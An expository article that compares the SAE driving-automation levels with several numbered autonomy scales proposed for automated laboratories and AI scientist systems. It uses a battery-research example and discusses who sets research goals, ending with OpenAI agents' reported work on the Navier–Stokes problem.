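# Whether driving-style autonomy levels fit open-ended scientific research

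## The SAE driving levels and the stages of research

The six SAE levels, numbered 0 to 5, classify a car's automated features by how a human and a machine share the work of driving. SAE International, an association of engineers and other technical experts from the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, defines the levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Since 2020, biologists, chemists and AI researchers have borrowed the numbers to describe how much of the research a machine can do on its own.

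A carmaker can give the label "Level 4" to a feature that drives on the motorway while the person in the driver's seat sleeps, and a developer can give the same label to software that turns an idea into a finished scientific paper. The car's level depends on a short list of fixed questions about who does what. For the software, somebody must first decide what corresponds to steering, the road and pulling over. An *autonomy ladder* is a scale that gives the whole research system one level. The main alternative, an *autonomy profile*, lists a separate level for each part of the research. Which of them describes a research system better depends on what the driving levels record and what research consists of.

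### The driving task and its limits

J3016 is based on the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. To define the task's limits, SAE International uses J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into three kinds of effort. Operational effort covers split-second corrections of the wheel or the brake. Tactical effort covers choices such as whether to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort covers whether to travel at all, when, where to and by what route. The dynamic driving task includes operational and tactical effort but not strategic effort.

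A feature also has an *operating domain* (SAE calls it the operational design domain), which is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. These can include the type of road, weather, time of day, speed or geographic area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. From Level 3 upwards, a feature with a limited domain must detect when it is about to leave that domain. For example, a motorway feature that needs visible lane markings can handle a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or following the car ahead, but it alerts the human if the markings stay missing for longer.

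The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. A human can take over the driving, or the human or the system can bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE describes a driverless car in a city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The scheme treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well inside its domain and still have no reliable way of handling its own failure.

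That separation creates an unusual human role at Level 3, the "fallback-ready user". This person need not watch the road but must respond when the system alerts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. SAE International compares this readiness to the way people notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it. At any moment, a person in the driver's seat is either a driver, a fallback-ready user or a passenger, though one person may take on all three roles in a single trip.

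### How a feature gets its level

Five questions do the sorting:

1. Does the feature either steer or control speed?
2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also watch the surroundings and respond to objects and events?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does it work only within a limited operating domain?

A feature that fails the opening question is at Level 0. Each further "yes", up to the question about fallback, moves a feature up one level, and a Level 4 feature with no limit on its domain becomes Level 5. A feature must also do sustained driving work to rise above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking stays at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Old-fashioned cruise control also stays there because it holds a speed without reacting to other cars.

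| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable | A person drives a car that has automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Human and system | Human | Human | Limited | Adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead while the driver steers |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited | A motorway feature keeps both lane and distance while the driver supervises |
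| 3 | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited | A traffic-jam feature drives on the motorway until the traffic clears |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited | A driverless taxi serves customers inside a fixed area |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited | A car drives itself to an airport, collects the family and brings them home, whatever the roads and weather a human driver could manage |

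"Unlimited" means that a Level 5 feature must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could. It may pull over and wait out a blinding snowstorm, because such a driver couldn't reasonably drive through one either.

Each step up to Level 4 hands another duty to the machine, but the step from Level 4 to Level 5 only widens the range of conditions in which the machine can drive. SAE International explains that who does the work and under what conditions are independent matters, and that the taxonomy combines them into one set of levels "for simplicity". An accurate description of a system from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both the level and the operating domain.

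Even for driving, the SAE level alone is a poor measure of how capable a machine is. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed courses where nothing can wander into their path. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

### What the number leaves out

No level, including Level 5, covers the choice of destination. SAE International states this exclusion in its definition of the driving task, in a footnote to the summary of the levels and in the closing discussion. In a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vans, software may set the timing, plan the routes and even select destinations. The committee treats these as strategic decisions that serve purposes defined by a human dispatcher, and they do not raise the vehicle's level. It avoids the word "autonomous" for a similar reason. In law, autonomy means self-government,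 and even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. Researchers who speak of "levels of autonomy" have therefore borrowed their numbers from a committee that rejected the term. They also have to decide how to treat the choice of a research question, which has no place in the driving scheme.

An SAE level usually describes a driving feature rather than a whole car. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the owner can switch them all off and drive at Level 0. At any moment, the car's level is that of the engaged feature. A level describes the whole vehicle only if the maker built it solely for driverless operation. A car with four features has something like an autonomy profile, but its features operate one at a time, whereas the stages of a research project affect one another.

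The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level based on what it knows of the feature's design, development and testing, because in SAE's view no practical set of tests could conclusively establish the level. The level describes how the feature and its user should share the work of driving. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it constantly. A Level 5 feature keeps its level when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback-ready user.

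An SAE level records how a driving feature is designed. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell people what their job is, but it makes the level poor evidence that the feature works. The manufacturer cannot choose any level it likes, though. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for its fallback is Level 3, however it is marketed. Anyone designing levels for research has to decide whether a level will record a system's design or be awarded for demonstrated results.

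The committee describes level assignments as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories and do not rank merit. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and the committee rules out fractions such as 2.5. The levels have not arrived in numerical order either. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, dates Waymo's Level 4 taxi service to 2020 and the first sale of a Level 3 car, by Honda, to 2021. It lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026.

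Despite the disclaimer, the levels do have an order of some kind, because a person gives up one more duty at each step from 0 to 4. SAE International lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on an earlier German scheme. The levels are probably best read as ranking how much of the driving a person has handed over, with difficulty, quality and value as separate questions.

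These four points apply to the 2021 edition. In September 2026, SAE International published a new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), with plainer short descriptions of each level. Its scope statement still bases the level on the engaged feature, and the roles on the system's design rather than on what a driver actually does.

### Where the levels came from, and the complaint about a race

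Two public bodies had numbered schemes before SAE did. In 2013 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set out five levels, from 0 to 4. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published its own in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's task force largely adopted the German levels, but it added Level 5, renamed some of the others and supplied supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition".

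The first edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) came out in January 2014 as a 12-page report, according to committee member Smith (2014) in *SAE defines six levels of driving automation*. It fully defined only the upper three levels and described the lower ones as points of reference. The 2021 edition has 41 pages and the 2026 edition has 52, and much of the added length is explanation. The committee revised the 2021 text partly to address concepts that readers had often misunderstood.

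In March 2021 a writer for The Next Web (2021) complained that carmakers and journalists, himself included, had turned the SAE levels into a race. Honda had just announced the first certified Level 3 car, and people were already discussing who would reach Level 5. The article drew on Liza Dixon, a human-machine interaction researcher who had posted the SAE passage denying that the levels are a ranking and had objected to labels like "L2+". The writer partly blamed the word "level", since video game players finish one level to get to the next.

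Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University raised a different objection in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021). He argued that the levels mostly reflect an engineer's view of the car, and he proposed categories based on what the person in the car is responsible for. His point has some force, because although J3016 defines the human's role at every level, a buyer who hears "Level 3" can't tell from the number that sleeping is forbidden.

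None of these critics counted how often people misread the levels, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Still, the misreading persists even though the driving standard, J3016, explicitly rejects it and a committee can issue corrections. The same misreading is likely when people apply the levels to research, which has no equivalent standard to cite against it.

### The stages of research

Driving comes with an agreed list of subtasks. Research has no official one, and a workable division is into seven stages:

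1. **Choosing the question:** deciding what is worth finding out.
2. **Forming hypotheses:** proposing answers that could turn out wrong.
3. **Designing:** deciding which experiment, calculation or survey would tell the answers apart.
4. **Running:** carrying out that plan and recording what happens.
5. **Analysing:** working out what the records support.
6. **Checking:** looking for errors and repeating the work to see whether the result holds.
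7. **Writing:** stating the claim and the evidence so that others can judge it.

A hypothetical project illustrates the stages. A small battery laboratory notices that cells with a cheap electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes, lose capacity quickly in warm rooms. The group could ask many questions about these cells, but it chooses to ask why they lose capacity, partly because a manufacturer wants to know and partly because the equipment is available. One member suspects that traces of water are the cause, since water can react with the electrolyte to form an acid that damages the electrode. If she is right, an additive that binds water should slow the loss.

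The experiment compares twelve cells with the additive to twelve without. All are kept at 45 degrees and charged and discharged 300 times, which takes about a month. The cells with the additive do keep more of their capacity, and a hasty group would write the paper at this point.

The analyst notices, however, that the benefit shows within the first ten cycles, which seems too early for slow damage by acid. So the group goes back from analysing to forming hypotheses. Perhaps the additive leaves a protective film on the electrode and the water hardly matters. To test this, the group designs a new experiment with thoroughly dried electrolyte. If the additive worked only by binding water, it should do nothing in dry cells, but it still helps.

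Then a colleague repeats the work with fresh materials and finds an effect half as large. After days of searching, he discovers that the original comparison cells were made from an older roll of electrode material. Because of this check, the team goes back to running experiments for another month. While they write up the new results, a reviewer asks whether the effect occurs at room temperature. Nobody knows, so they run more cells.

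The published claim is that the additive slows early fading at 45 degrees in this type of cell, even when the electrolyte is dry. This claim is narrower than the group's original question and, in a way, answers a different one. The project went through the seven stages in order at most once. The group went back each time because someone found a result suspicious, and each time they returned to a different earlier stage. A driver who meets a closed road also has to turn back, but usually still wants to reach the same destination.

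Machines can be used at more than one point in this project. Suppose people give an automated laboratory three additives, a range of concentrations for each, and the goal of retaining the most capacity after 300 cycles. The machine mixes an electrolyte, tests the cells, analyses the measurements and chooses the next mixture. This is a *closed loop*, in which a system's results determine its next experiment without a human choosing it. A *self-driving laboratory* is an automated laboratory that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop within a defined space, here the permitted mixtures. It might find a better recipe than the group would by hand. It would not test whether water was the cause unless somebody had built that question into the search.

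An *AI scientist system* is software, sometimes combined with robots, that covers more of the project by linking several research stages, from idea to result or paper. It might propose the water hypothesis, design the test with dried electrolyte, analyse the data and draft the article, while people or robots assemble the cells. Such a system may still lack depth at any one stage. For example, it could draft the whole article but miss the old roll of electrode material, which the colleague found by going through the stock.

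Self-driving laboratories and AI scientist systems both take over some *direction-setting*, which means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. In a self-driving laboratory, people choose the question and the machine chooses the next mixture. An AI scientist system may choose both the question and the experiments, or it may start from a question a person gives it, and readers can't tell which from the name alone.

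## Autonomy ladders for science built on the driving levels

The term "AI scientist" is vague, and a numbered level could clarify it if everyone used the number the same way. Since 2020, researchers have proposed at least eight numbered ladders for science. Some started from the SAE driving levels, while others share little with them beyond the numbering.

### The investigator as driver

Synthetic biologists engineer organisms, often by designing stretches of DNA and testing what they do in living cells. Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted the SAE levels to this work because they found it still slow and largely manual. In their analogy the investigator drives the laboratory, the equipment is the vehicle, and the organism that the investigator wants to build is the destination. Reagents and instruments from outside suppliers correspond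 to petrol and spare parts, so a laboratory that buys them loses no autonomy. The six levels are:

- Level 0, no autonomy: people do essentially all the work, as they did in most laboratories in 2020.
- Level 1, investigator assistance: machines help with narrow, laborious tasks. A pipetting robot is an example, and somebody usually has to set it up carefully for each job.
- Level 2, partial autonomy: the system offers help of its own accord. It may check its operation against a list of likely problems or fill in the details of a sketchy experiment plan.
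- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the machine runs several cycles of designing, building and testing without a person and begins to interpret routine analyses. It calls on people only when something anomalous happens or a batch is finished.
- Level 4, highly autonomous investigation: the system works like a laboratory assistant that carries out every protocol and the routine data analysis. A person still decides what the data mean for the goal and adjusts the plan.
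- Level 5, machine investigator: the human becomes a manager who sets goals and receives results.

Level 3 is the big step here, as it is in driving. A laboratory reaches it when its separate machines work as one system, whereas a driving feature reaches it when nobody has to watch the road while it is driving. Each laboratory component must already be at Level 2 and must adapt to results from the others. For example, if a machine fails to build a designed piece of DNA, the next round of design should at least avoid proposing the same piece again.

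The last step, from Level 4 to Level 5, also differs. SAE only widens the driving conditions, while Beal and Rogers give the machine one more job, interpreting data in light of the goal. They treat breadth separately, as "scope", so a machine investigator that works with only one kind of organism could still be at Level 5, while a car that drives in only one city could not. A person still chooses the goal, as a person chooses a car's destination.

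### What people still have to supply

*Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, by Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, was also inspired by the SAE levels but has seven levels. Takahashi conceived the scale at a workshop in London in February 2020, and the paper went online in October 2024 under its Japanese title, *科学AIの自律性レベル*. He reasons that a machine becomes more useful as people need to instruct it less often and less directly. Cruise control saves a driver from working the pedals, and a car that needs only a destination saves the driver more work. He therefore defines each level by what people must still give the machine.

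| Level | What people supply | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | Calculates what the program specifies | A weather simulation |
| 1 | The possible solutions and a way to score them | Searches a closed system, where it can compute every score itself | Playing Go |
| 2 | The range to search and a way to score results | Searches an open system, where each score requires a real experiment | Finding the best conditions for growing cells |
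| 3 | The form that hypotheses may take, a way to build the first model, and a way to value new information | Generates hypotheses in that form and plans tests of them | A robot that improves a model of yeast metabolism |
| 4 | The subject and a way to value new information | Searches over the form of hypotheses as well, and may call for new instruments | Automated machine-learning research, within a narrow area |
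| 5 | The purpose of the research | Turns the purpose into a plan and decides how to value information | None |
| 6 | Nothing | Sets its own purpose and pursues it | None |

Takahashi illustrates the difference between Levels 3 and 4 with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers explained this by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. A machine that could only adjust the orbits of known planets would never have proposed Neptune, because its hypotheses could not include a new object.

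Takahashi places testing a hypothesis supplied by someone else at Level 5, above inventing hypotheses at Levels 3 and 4. He admits that this looks backwards, but argues that a machine must understand whatever claim it is given, including its ambiguities, before it can decide what would count as a test. He also concedes that the number and order of the middle levels are partly arbitrary and should depend on the scale's purpose. He intends his scale mainly as a roadmap for developers.

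Level 6 has no counterpart in J3016, which leaves the destination to people at every level. Takahashi also departs from the driving scheme by leaving problem difficulty out of his levels. He expects machines to reach Level 4 early on trivial problems while remaining at Level 2 on complicated ones. A high level does not imply good performance either. If bioengineers built an artificial cell with simple genetic circuits, and it worked out by trial and error how to survive, Takahashi would count it as Level 6 in a broad sense.

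That cell would rank very low on the scale that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025). They compare a Level 3 system to an undergraduate or master's student and a Level 4 system to someone with a doctorate or a professorship. Their Level 5, "Pioneer", is a machine that does science better than people. The scale ranks ability as much as independence, even though a brilliant system may work under close supervision and a poor one may run unattended.

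### How the other ladders define their levels

Four of the remaining ladders differ in scope. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) uses five levels adapted from SAE's to review laboratories in chemistry, materials science and biology. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (Mroz, Basford and colleagues, 2025) classifies "robotic chemists" from A1 to A5. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that perform several stages of research, has five levels, from L0 to L4. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) has six levels, from 0 to 5, and King wants them to replace the overlapping schemes in use.

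| Level | Tobias and Wahab | Mroz and colleagues | *AutoResearch AI* | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | People lead, perform and verify everything | AI performs only the calculations and searches that people request |
| 1 | Machines assist with defined tasks | Machines perform single tasks | People lead, and AI helps with limited tasks | The system performs one limited scientific task |
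| 2 | The system takes over at least one intellectual step, such as writing a protocol | Machines perform several steps in a row, with human setup and supervision | AI performs substantial parts of the work, and people verify it | The system links several tasks, but people repeatedly select, approve or pass on information |
| 3 | The system runs whole cycles of research and needs people only for anomalies | Machines make and characterise substances and need people only for the unexpected | AI coordinates most of the work, and people handle exceptions | The system runs a closed loop within a set question and a set range of experiments |
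| 4 | The system also writes protocols and revises the hypotheses that people gave it | Machines perform entire workflows, including setup, and adapt to unusual conditions | AI completes routine research without people, though institutions may audit it | The system asks its own subsidiary questions within a broad area that people define |
| 5 | People only set high-level goals, maintain the machine and receive results | Machines do everything, including their own maintenance and the handling of hazards | – | The system identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods |

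Tobias and Wahab credit SAE directly. Mroz and colleagues don't mention it when they set out their levels, but they call A3 to A5 "conditional", "high" and "full" automation, which are SAE's names for Levels 3 to 5. King and *AutoResearch AI* introduce their levels without referring to driving, and those levels resemble SAE's mostly in their numbering and the general idea of a gradual handover.

The top levels differ more than their shared numbering suggests. Tobias and Wahab, like Beal and Rogers, have a person set the goal even at Level 5. Mroz and colleagues define A5 largely by physical independence. A machine that can repair itself and deal with a chemical hazard has something close to a driverless car's fallback. King's Level 5 and Takahashi's Level 6 include choosing the problem. A laboratory described as having reached "full autonomy" could therefore fit any of these definitions.

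King also separates a system's level from its capability, breadth, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. SAE similarly warns that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2. King's distinction also addresses the confusion that Zhang and colleagues' student-to-professor scale can cause.

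### Why a shared facility might not want Level 5

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) introduces the BASE scale, which borrows more from driverless-car engineering than any other ladder. Le Houx derived it from J3016 for large facilities that produce intense beams of X-rays or neutrons. Visiting teams use these beams to look inside materials, typically for 48 to 96 hours. They need software that works as soon as they arrive at the beamline, or experimental station, whereas a laboratory that owns its microscope can spend weeks training software on it.

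At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 a script carries out a fixed list of measurements and continues even if the sample falls apart. A Level 2 system adjusts itself using simple readings, for example to keep the beam in focus. A Level 3 system interprets the data as they arrive and aims at features the user cares about, such as the notches where a battery particle is likely to crack. It works within a stated operating domain, which may specify the kinds of sample, the range of beam energies and how far the motors may move. If conditions leave that domain, control returns to a person. A Level 4 system plans a campaign across many samples while a person keeps a veto. A Level 5 system forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its physical models without human intervention.

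Le Houx ties Level 3 to a time limit because beamline data are often unreadable in raw form. A car's camera records a recognizable image of a stop sign, but in X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many projections, a computer must reconstruct the sample before anyone can see a crack in it. The total delay includes reading the detector, transferring, reconstructing and interpreting the data, and moving the equipment. It must be no longer than *t*/κ, where *t* is the time in which the sample changes noticeably and κ is a safety factor of at least 10.

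Suppose a crack grows at one micrometre per second and the experimenters want to follow it in steps of 100 nanometres. The crack advances one step every 100 milliseconds, so the loop has 10 milliseconds to respond. Sending a single 100-megabyte image over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes about 80 milliseconds, so the system misses its deadline before it analyses anything. Le Houx suggests steering by smaller signals, such as a few flat projections, and leaving the full reconstruction until later.

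A system that misses the deadline drops from Level 3 to passive recording at Level 1, so the same software could be at Level 3 for a slow crack and Level 1 for a fast one. A driving feature, by contrast, keeps its level even on a road it can't handle. Because a BASE level depends partly on the experiment, it is more informative about a particular experiment but less useful as a permanent label for a product.

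Le Houx accepts Level 5 as an aspiration for laboratories that own their equipment, but considers it an "unacceptable operational risk" at a shared national facility. An agent that controls the hardware could drive a motor into a detector, destroy the chamber that holds a sample, or lose the beam and damage the magnets. Repairs are expensive, and the facility loses time during them. Visitors also bring such varied experiments that an agent will keep encountering conditions outside its training. Le Houx warns that agents trained only on data can be confidently wrong in those conditions.

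An agent that seeks out surprising data will seek out readings from broken equipment, because a faulty detector produces very surprising data. Le Houx would require the agent to check its instruments before it accepts an anomaly as a discovery. He would at first limit Level 4 to well-understood work, such as mapping how a material responds to changing conditions. Experiments that look for unknown kinds of failure would stay at Level 3, with a person confirming the results.

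The argument about cost is persuasive for a particle accelerator, and it doesn't depend on whether machines can do good science. It is weaker if Le Houx's other proposals work. He wants facilities to install hardware interlocks that block any unsafe movement, whatever the software commands. With reliable interlocks, even a Level 5 agent couldn't smash a detector, and the main remaining objection would be wasted beamtime. He gives no accident figures and describes BASE as a theoretical blueprint, so the size of the risk is unclear. Still, he is the clearest example in this group of a designer who doesn't treat the highest level as the goal for everyone.

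### The same system on different ladders

If the ladders measured the same thing, they would place a given system at roughly the same level. Three well-known systems appear on more than one ladder.

| Ladder | Highest level | Liverpool mobile robot chemist | A-Lab | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beal and Rogers | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Takahashi | 6 | 2 | – | 4, within a narrow area |
| Tobias and Wahab | 5 | 3 | 4 | – |
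| Mroz and colleagues | A5 | A4 | – | – |
| Le Houx | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| *AutoResearch AI* | L4 | – | – | L2 |

The mobile robot chemist, built at the University of Liverpool, moves around a laboratory and operates its equipment. It performed 688 experiments in eight days and found improved catalysts for producing hydrogen from water. Takahashi puts it at Level 2 because it optimised a result over a range of possibilities and proposed no hypotheses about why one catalyst worked better. Tobias and Wahab similarly describe it as a statistical search without any model of chemical theory, but they put it at Level 3 because their definition of that level requires only that the experimental loop run without people.

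Mroz and colleagues place the robot at A4 and emphasise that it navigates laboratories and adapts to different layouts. They place RoboChem, a University of Amsterdam platform that also chooses and refines its own reaction conditions, only at A3. Since both machines select their own experiments, the robot seems to rank higher mostly because of its physical range.

Tobias and Wahab's review describes a second scale, which they call comparable to the first, but the two could put the mobile chemist at different levels. The second scale rates software and hardware separately from 0 to 3 and then combines the ratings into an overall level. The mobile chemist ran many cycles within a space that people had defined, which gives it a 2 for software, and it automated at least a whole workflow, which gives it at least a 2 for hardware. Together those ratings appear to make it Level 4.

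A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. People give it target compounds, and it proposes recipes, runs them with robots, checks the products by X-ray diffraction and tries to improve the recipes that fail. Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of Level 5, but Tobias and Wahab put it at Level 4 and list Level 5 as "not yet achieved". They disagree about how much people can specify at the start. Le Houx looks at whether a person intervenes once the loop is running, and he treats Level 5 as another name for the self-driving laboratory. For Tobias and Wahab, a self-driving laboratory begins at Level 3, and a Level 5 system needs only a broad research goal, which is much less specific than a list of compounds to make.

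Le Houx uses Level 5 somewhat inconsistently. Later in the same paper he calls fully autonomous discovery "a theoretical horizon", which is hard to reconcile with A-Lab having demonstrated it. He may have meant that it is a distant prospect for national facilities. He also rates one group of beamline agents "Level 2+", the kind of in-between label that SAE rules out for cars.

The AI Scientist (2024), a system developed by a group centred on the company Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine-learning research, modifies and runs code to test them, interprets the results, writes a paper and reviews it. Takahashi rates it Level 4 in machine-learning research because it states its ideas in free-form ordinary language and tests them in a closed loop. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2 because people must still judge whether its results are valid, new and reproducible.

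Both placements can be right, because Takahashi's scale measures what people have to contribute, while the one in *AutoResearch AI* measures whether they have to check the results. To reach L3 on the latter scale, a system must produce credible science without someone routinely inspecting each important step. Linking more stages together isn't enough. A system could therefore rise from L2 to L3 because its work became more trustworthy, even if its tasks stayed the same. Unlike SAE, *AutoResearch AI* in effect bases its upper levels on performance.

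The AI Scientist can't perform the physical experiments that define Level 2, yet Takahashi ranks it two levels above the Liverpool robot. He recognises that it works in a closed computational world and compares its position to the relation between Levels 1 and 2. Each driving level up to 4 builds on the one below, but on Takahashi's scale a system can reach a high level in one field without the abilities that a lower level requires in another.

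Two surveys use the label L4 for very different degrees of autonomy. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 26 publications on automated research, most of them about computational work. They used L4 for closed-loop autonomy and found nine systems at that level. Seven of the nine mechanically re-ran experiments, and the evidence for an eighth was its developers' claims, with no outside check. *AutoResearch AI* reserves L4 for research that can routinely be completed without people, and it finds no system at that level.

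Ding and colleagues also had a second person code the publications. The two coders agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about which materials its developers had released. This is limited evidence from one survey, but it suggests that a shared definition wouldn't remove all the disagreement. It is often harder to tell whether a machine or a person really made a decision than whether a developer has published code.

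### Where a single ladder works

There is less disagreement about ordinary self-driving laboratories. Beal and Rogers, Tobias and Wahab, and King all put closing the loop at Level 3. In these laboratories, people have fixed the question and the range of permitted experiments, which serves as the operating domain, and a measurement gives the machine the result of each experiment. The level only has to describe how much of the repeated cycle people still perform, and a single number can do that fairly well. Staff can also tell from the level what their job is, since at Level 3 they can leave the machine alone until it reports an anomaly or finishes.

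Le Houx wants facility directors to be able to order a beamline that supports Level 3 within a stated operating domain, rather than just an "autonomous" one. They could then hold the supplier to that specification. The threshold also excludes a laboratory whose robots work fast but follow a fixed script, because working fast doesn't make the process closed-loop.

Beal and Rogers used their ladder to find out what was holding synthetic biology back. In 2020 the most advanced demonstrations had reached Level 3, and the robot scientists Adam and Eve, which studied yeast genes and searched for drugs, had arguably reached Level 4. Widely available tools reached Level 2 at best, and only in parts of the workflow. One of them, Cello, designs genetic circuits from a description of what they should do, but it depends on a library of carefully measured parts that people compiled largely by hand. People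 also moved information from one stage to the next mostly by hand. Beal and Rogers concluded that the field needed common standards for protocols and data.

They also cautioned that the advanced systems in the demonstrations were fragile and narrow, and that each had needed a great deal of preparation. In their analogy, these laboratories were still driving on a "closed test course", far from the unpredictable conditions of most research.

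The Level 3 threshold is clear enough to apply to old machines. Tobias and Wahab describe a chemistry robot from 1988 that mixed drug molecules with an acid, measured how much product formed, and adjusted the amount of acid or the reaction time to get more. It meets their criteria for Level 3, as does the Liverpool robot of 2020. The shared rating correctly reflects that people set the problem and the machine chose the experiments in both laboratories, but it does not capture that the later robot could find its way around a room and searched a much larger space of recipes.

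## Who chooses the goal and sets the limits of the work

Self-driving laboratories fit a single ladder fairly well because people have already decided what they are for. The fit is worse for a system that is supposed to find its own problems. The argument against it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A driving level, even Level 5, records who does the driving and not who picked the destination.
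2. Ladders for science put choosing the problem on the top level.
3. Choosing a problem is different work from solving it, and a system may be able to do one without the other.
4. The last step on these ladders therefore measures something different from the steps below it, and one number cannot stand for both.

J3016 clearly supports the first premise, but the second is true of only some ladders, such as King's and Takahashi's. The argument does not apply to the ladders of Beal and Rogers or Tobias and Wahab, which leave the goal to a person even at the top level. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SAE levels to software that manages and analyses data. On its ladder, an agent finds its own tasks at Level 4, one level below the top, where it monitors databases and finds problems to fix without instructions. A Level 5 agent invents new methods.

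The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which some existing systems support. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe SciMuse, a project that uses AI to generate research ideas. More than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society helped to rate over 4,000 of these ideas. SciMuse suggests questions but runs no experiments, while a self-driving laboratory does the reverse. People decide which of SciMuse's ideas to pursue, so it only partly chooses the problem.

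A Level 5 car can do everything a Level 4 car does, but a research system that proposes good questions may be unable to do any of the work on the levels below. This difference weakens one possible defense of a single scale for research, which is that SAE's last step also changes what the scale measures, since it widens the driving conditions without giving the car a new duty.

### Four meanings of "goal"

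"Goal" can mean at least four things in research, and the battery laboratory's project included all of them:

- The field is the broad area of work, such as battery electrolytes.
- The question is what the project tries to find out, such as why the cells lose capacity in warm rooms.
- The success criterion is what counts as an answer, such as more capacity left after 300 cycles.
- The sub-questions come up on the way, such as whether the additive still helps when the electrolyte is dry.

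For a car, an address settles most of the goal and limits, because it determines both where to go and when the trip is over. In research, choosing a question may not determine when the work is finished. A group that asks why its battery cells lose capacity could stop when it has a better recipe or continue until it has an explanation, and these criteria call for different experiments.

### A laboratory that maximises a yield

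King mentions automated flow platforms that have optimised a reaction's yield (the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product) together with process intensity and scale-up. In such a laboratory, people choose the reaction, the quantities to maximise and the range of conditions, and the machine chooses the next temperature or concentration. Each of the machine's choices is a sub-question of a sort, such as whether 70 degrees would do better than 60, but people fixed the form of all these questions in advance.

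People can also leave part of the criterion open. Fast-Cat, another laboratory in King's survey, mapped Pareto fronts for catalysts. A Pareto front is the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Chemists then choose among the trade-offs the machine has mapped.

### Agents that attack a famous problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found such a singularity.

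OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to show who decided what. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the official problem statement. The flow stays smooth in versions A and B and can break down in versions C and D.

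The researchers also set some easier problems, including one that dropped viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, which turns the equations into the simpler Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the solution to the Euler problem. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof of version C, in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

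People therefore chose the field and the question, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had set the success criterion 26 years earlier. The agents apparently found most of the sub-questions, but people picked the Euler problem as a stepping stone and guided the groups with follow-up prompts. OpenAI describes these prompts without quoting them, so outsiders cannot judge how far they steered the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents "autonomous" but also says they worked under the mathematicians' direction. Both descriptions are fair, because the first fits the sub-questions and the second fits the larger goals.

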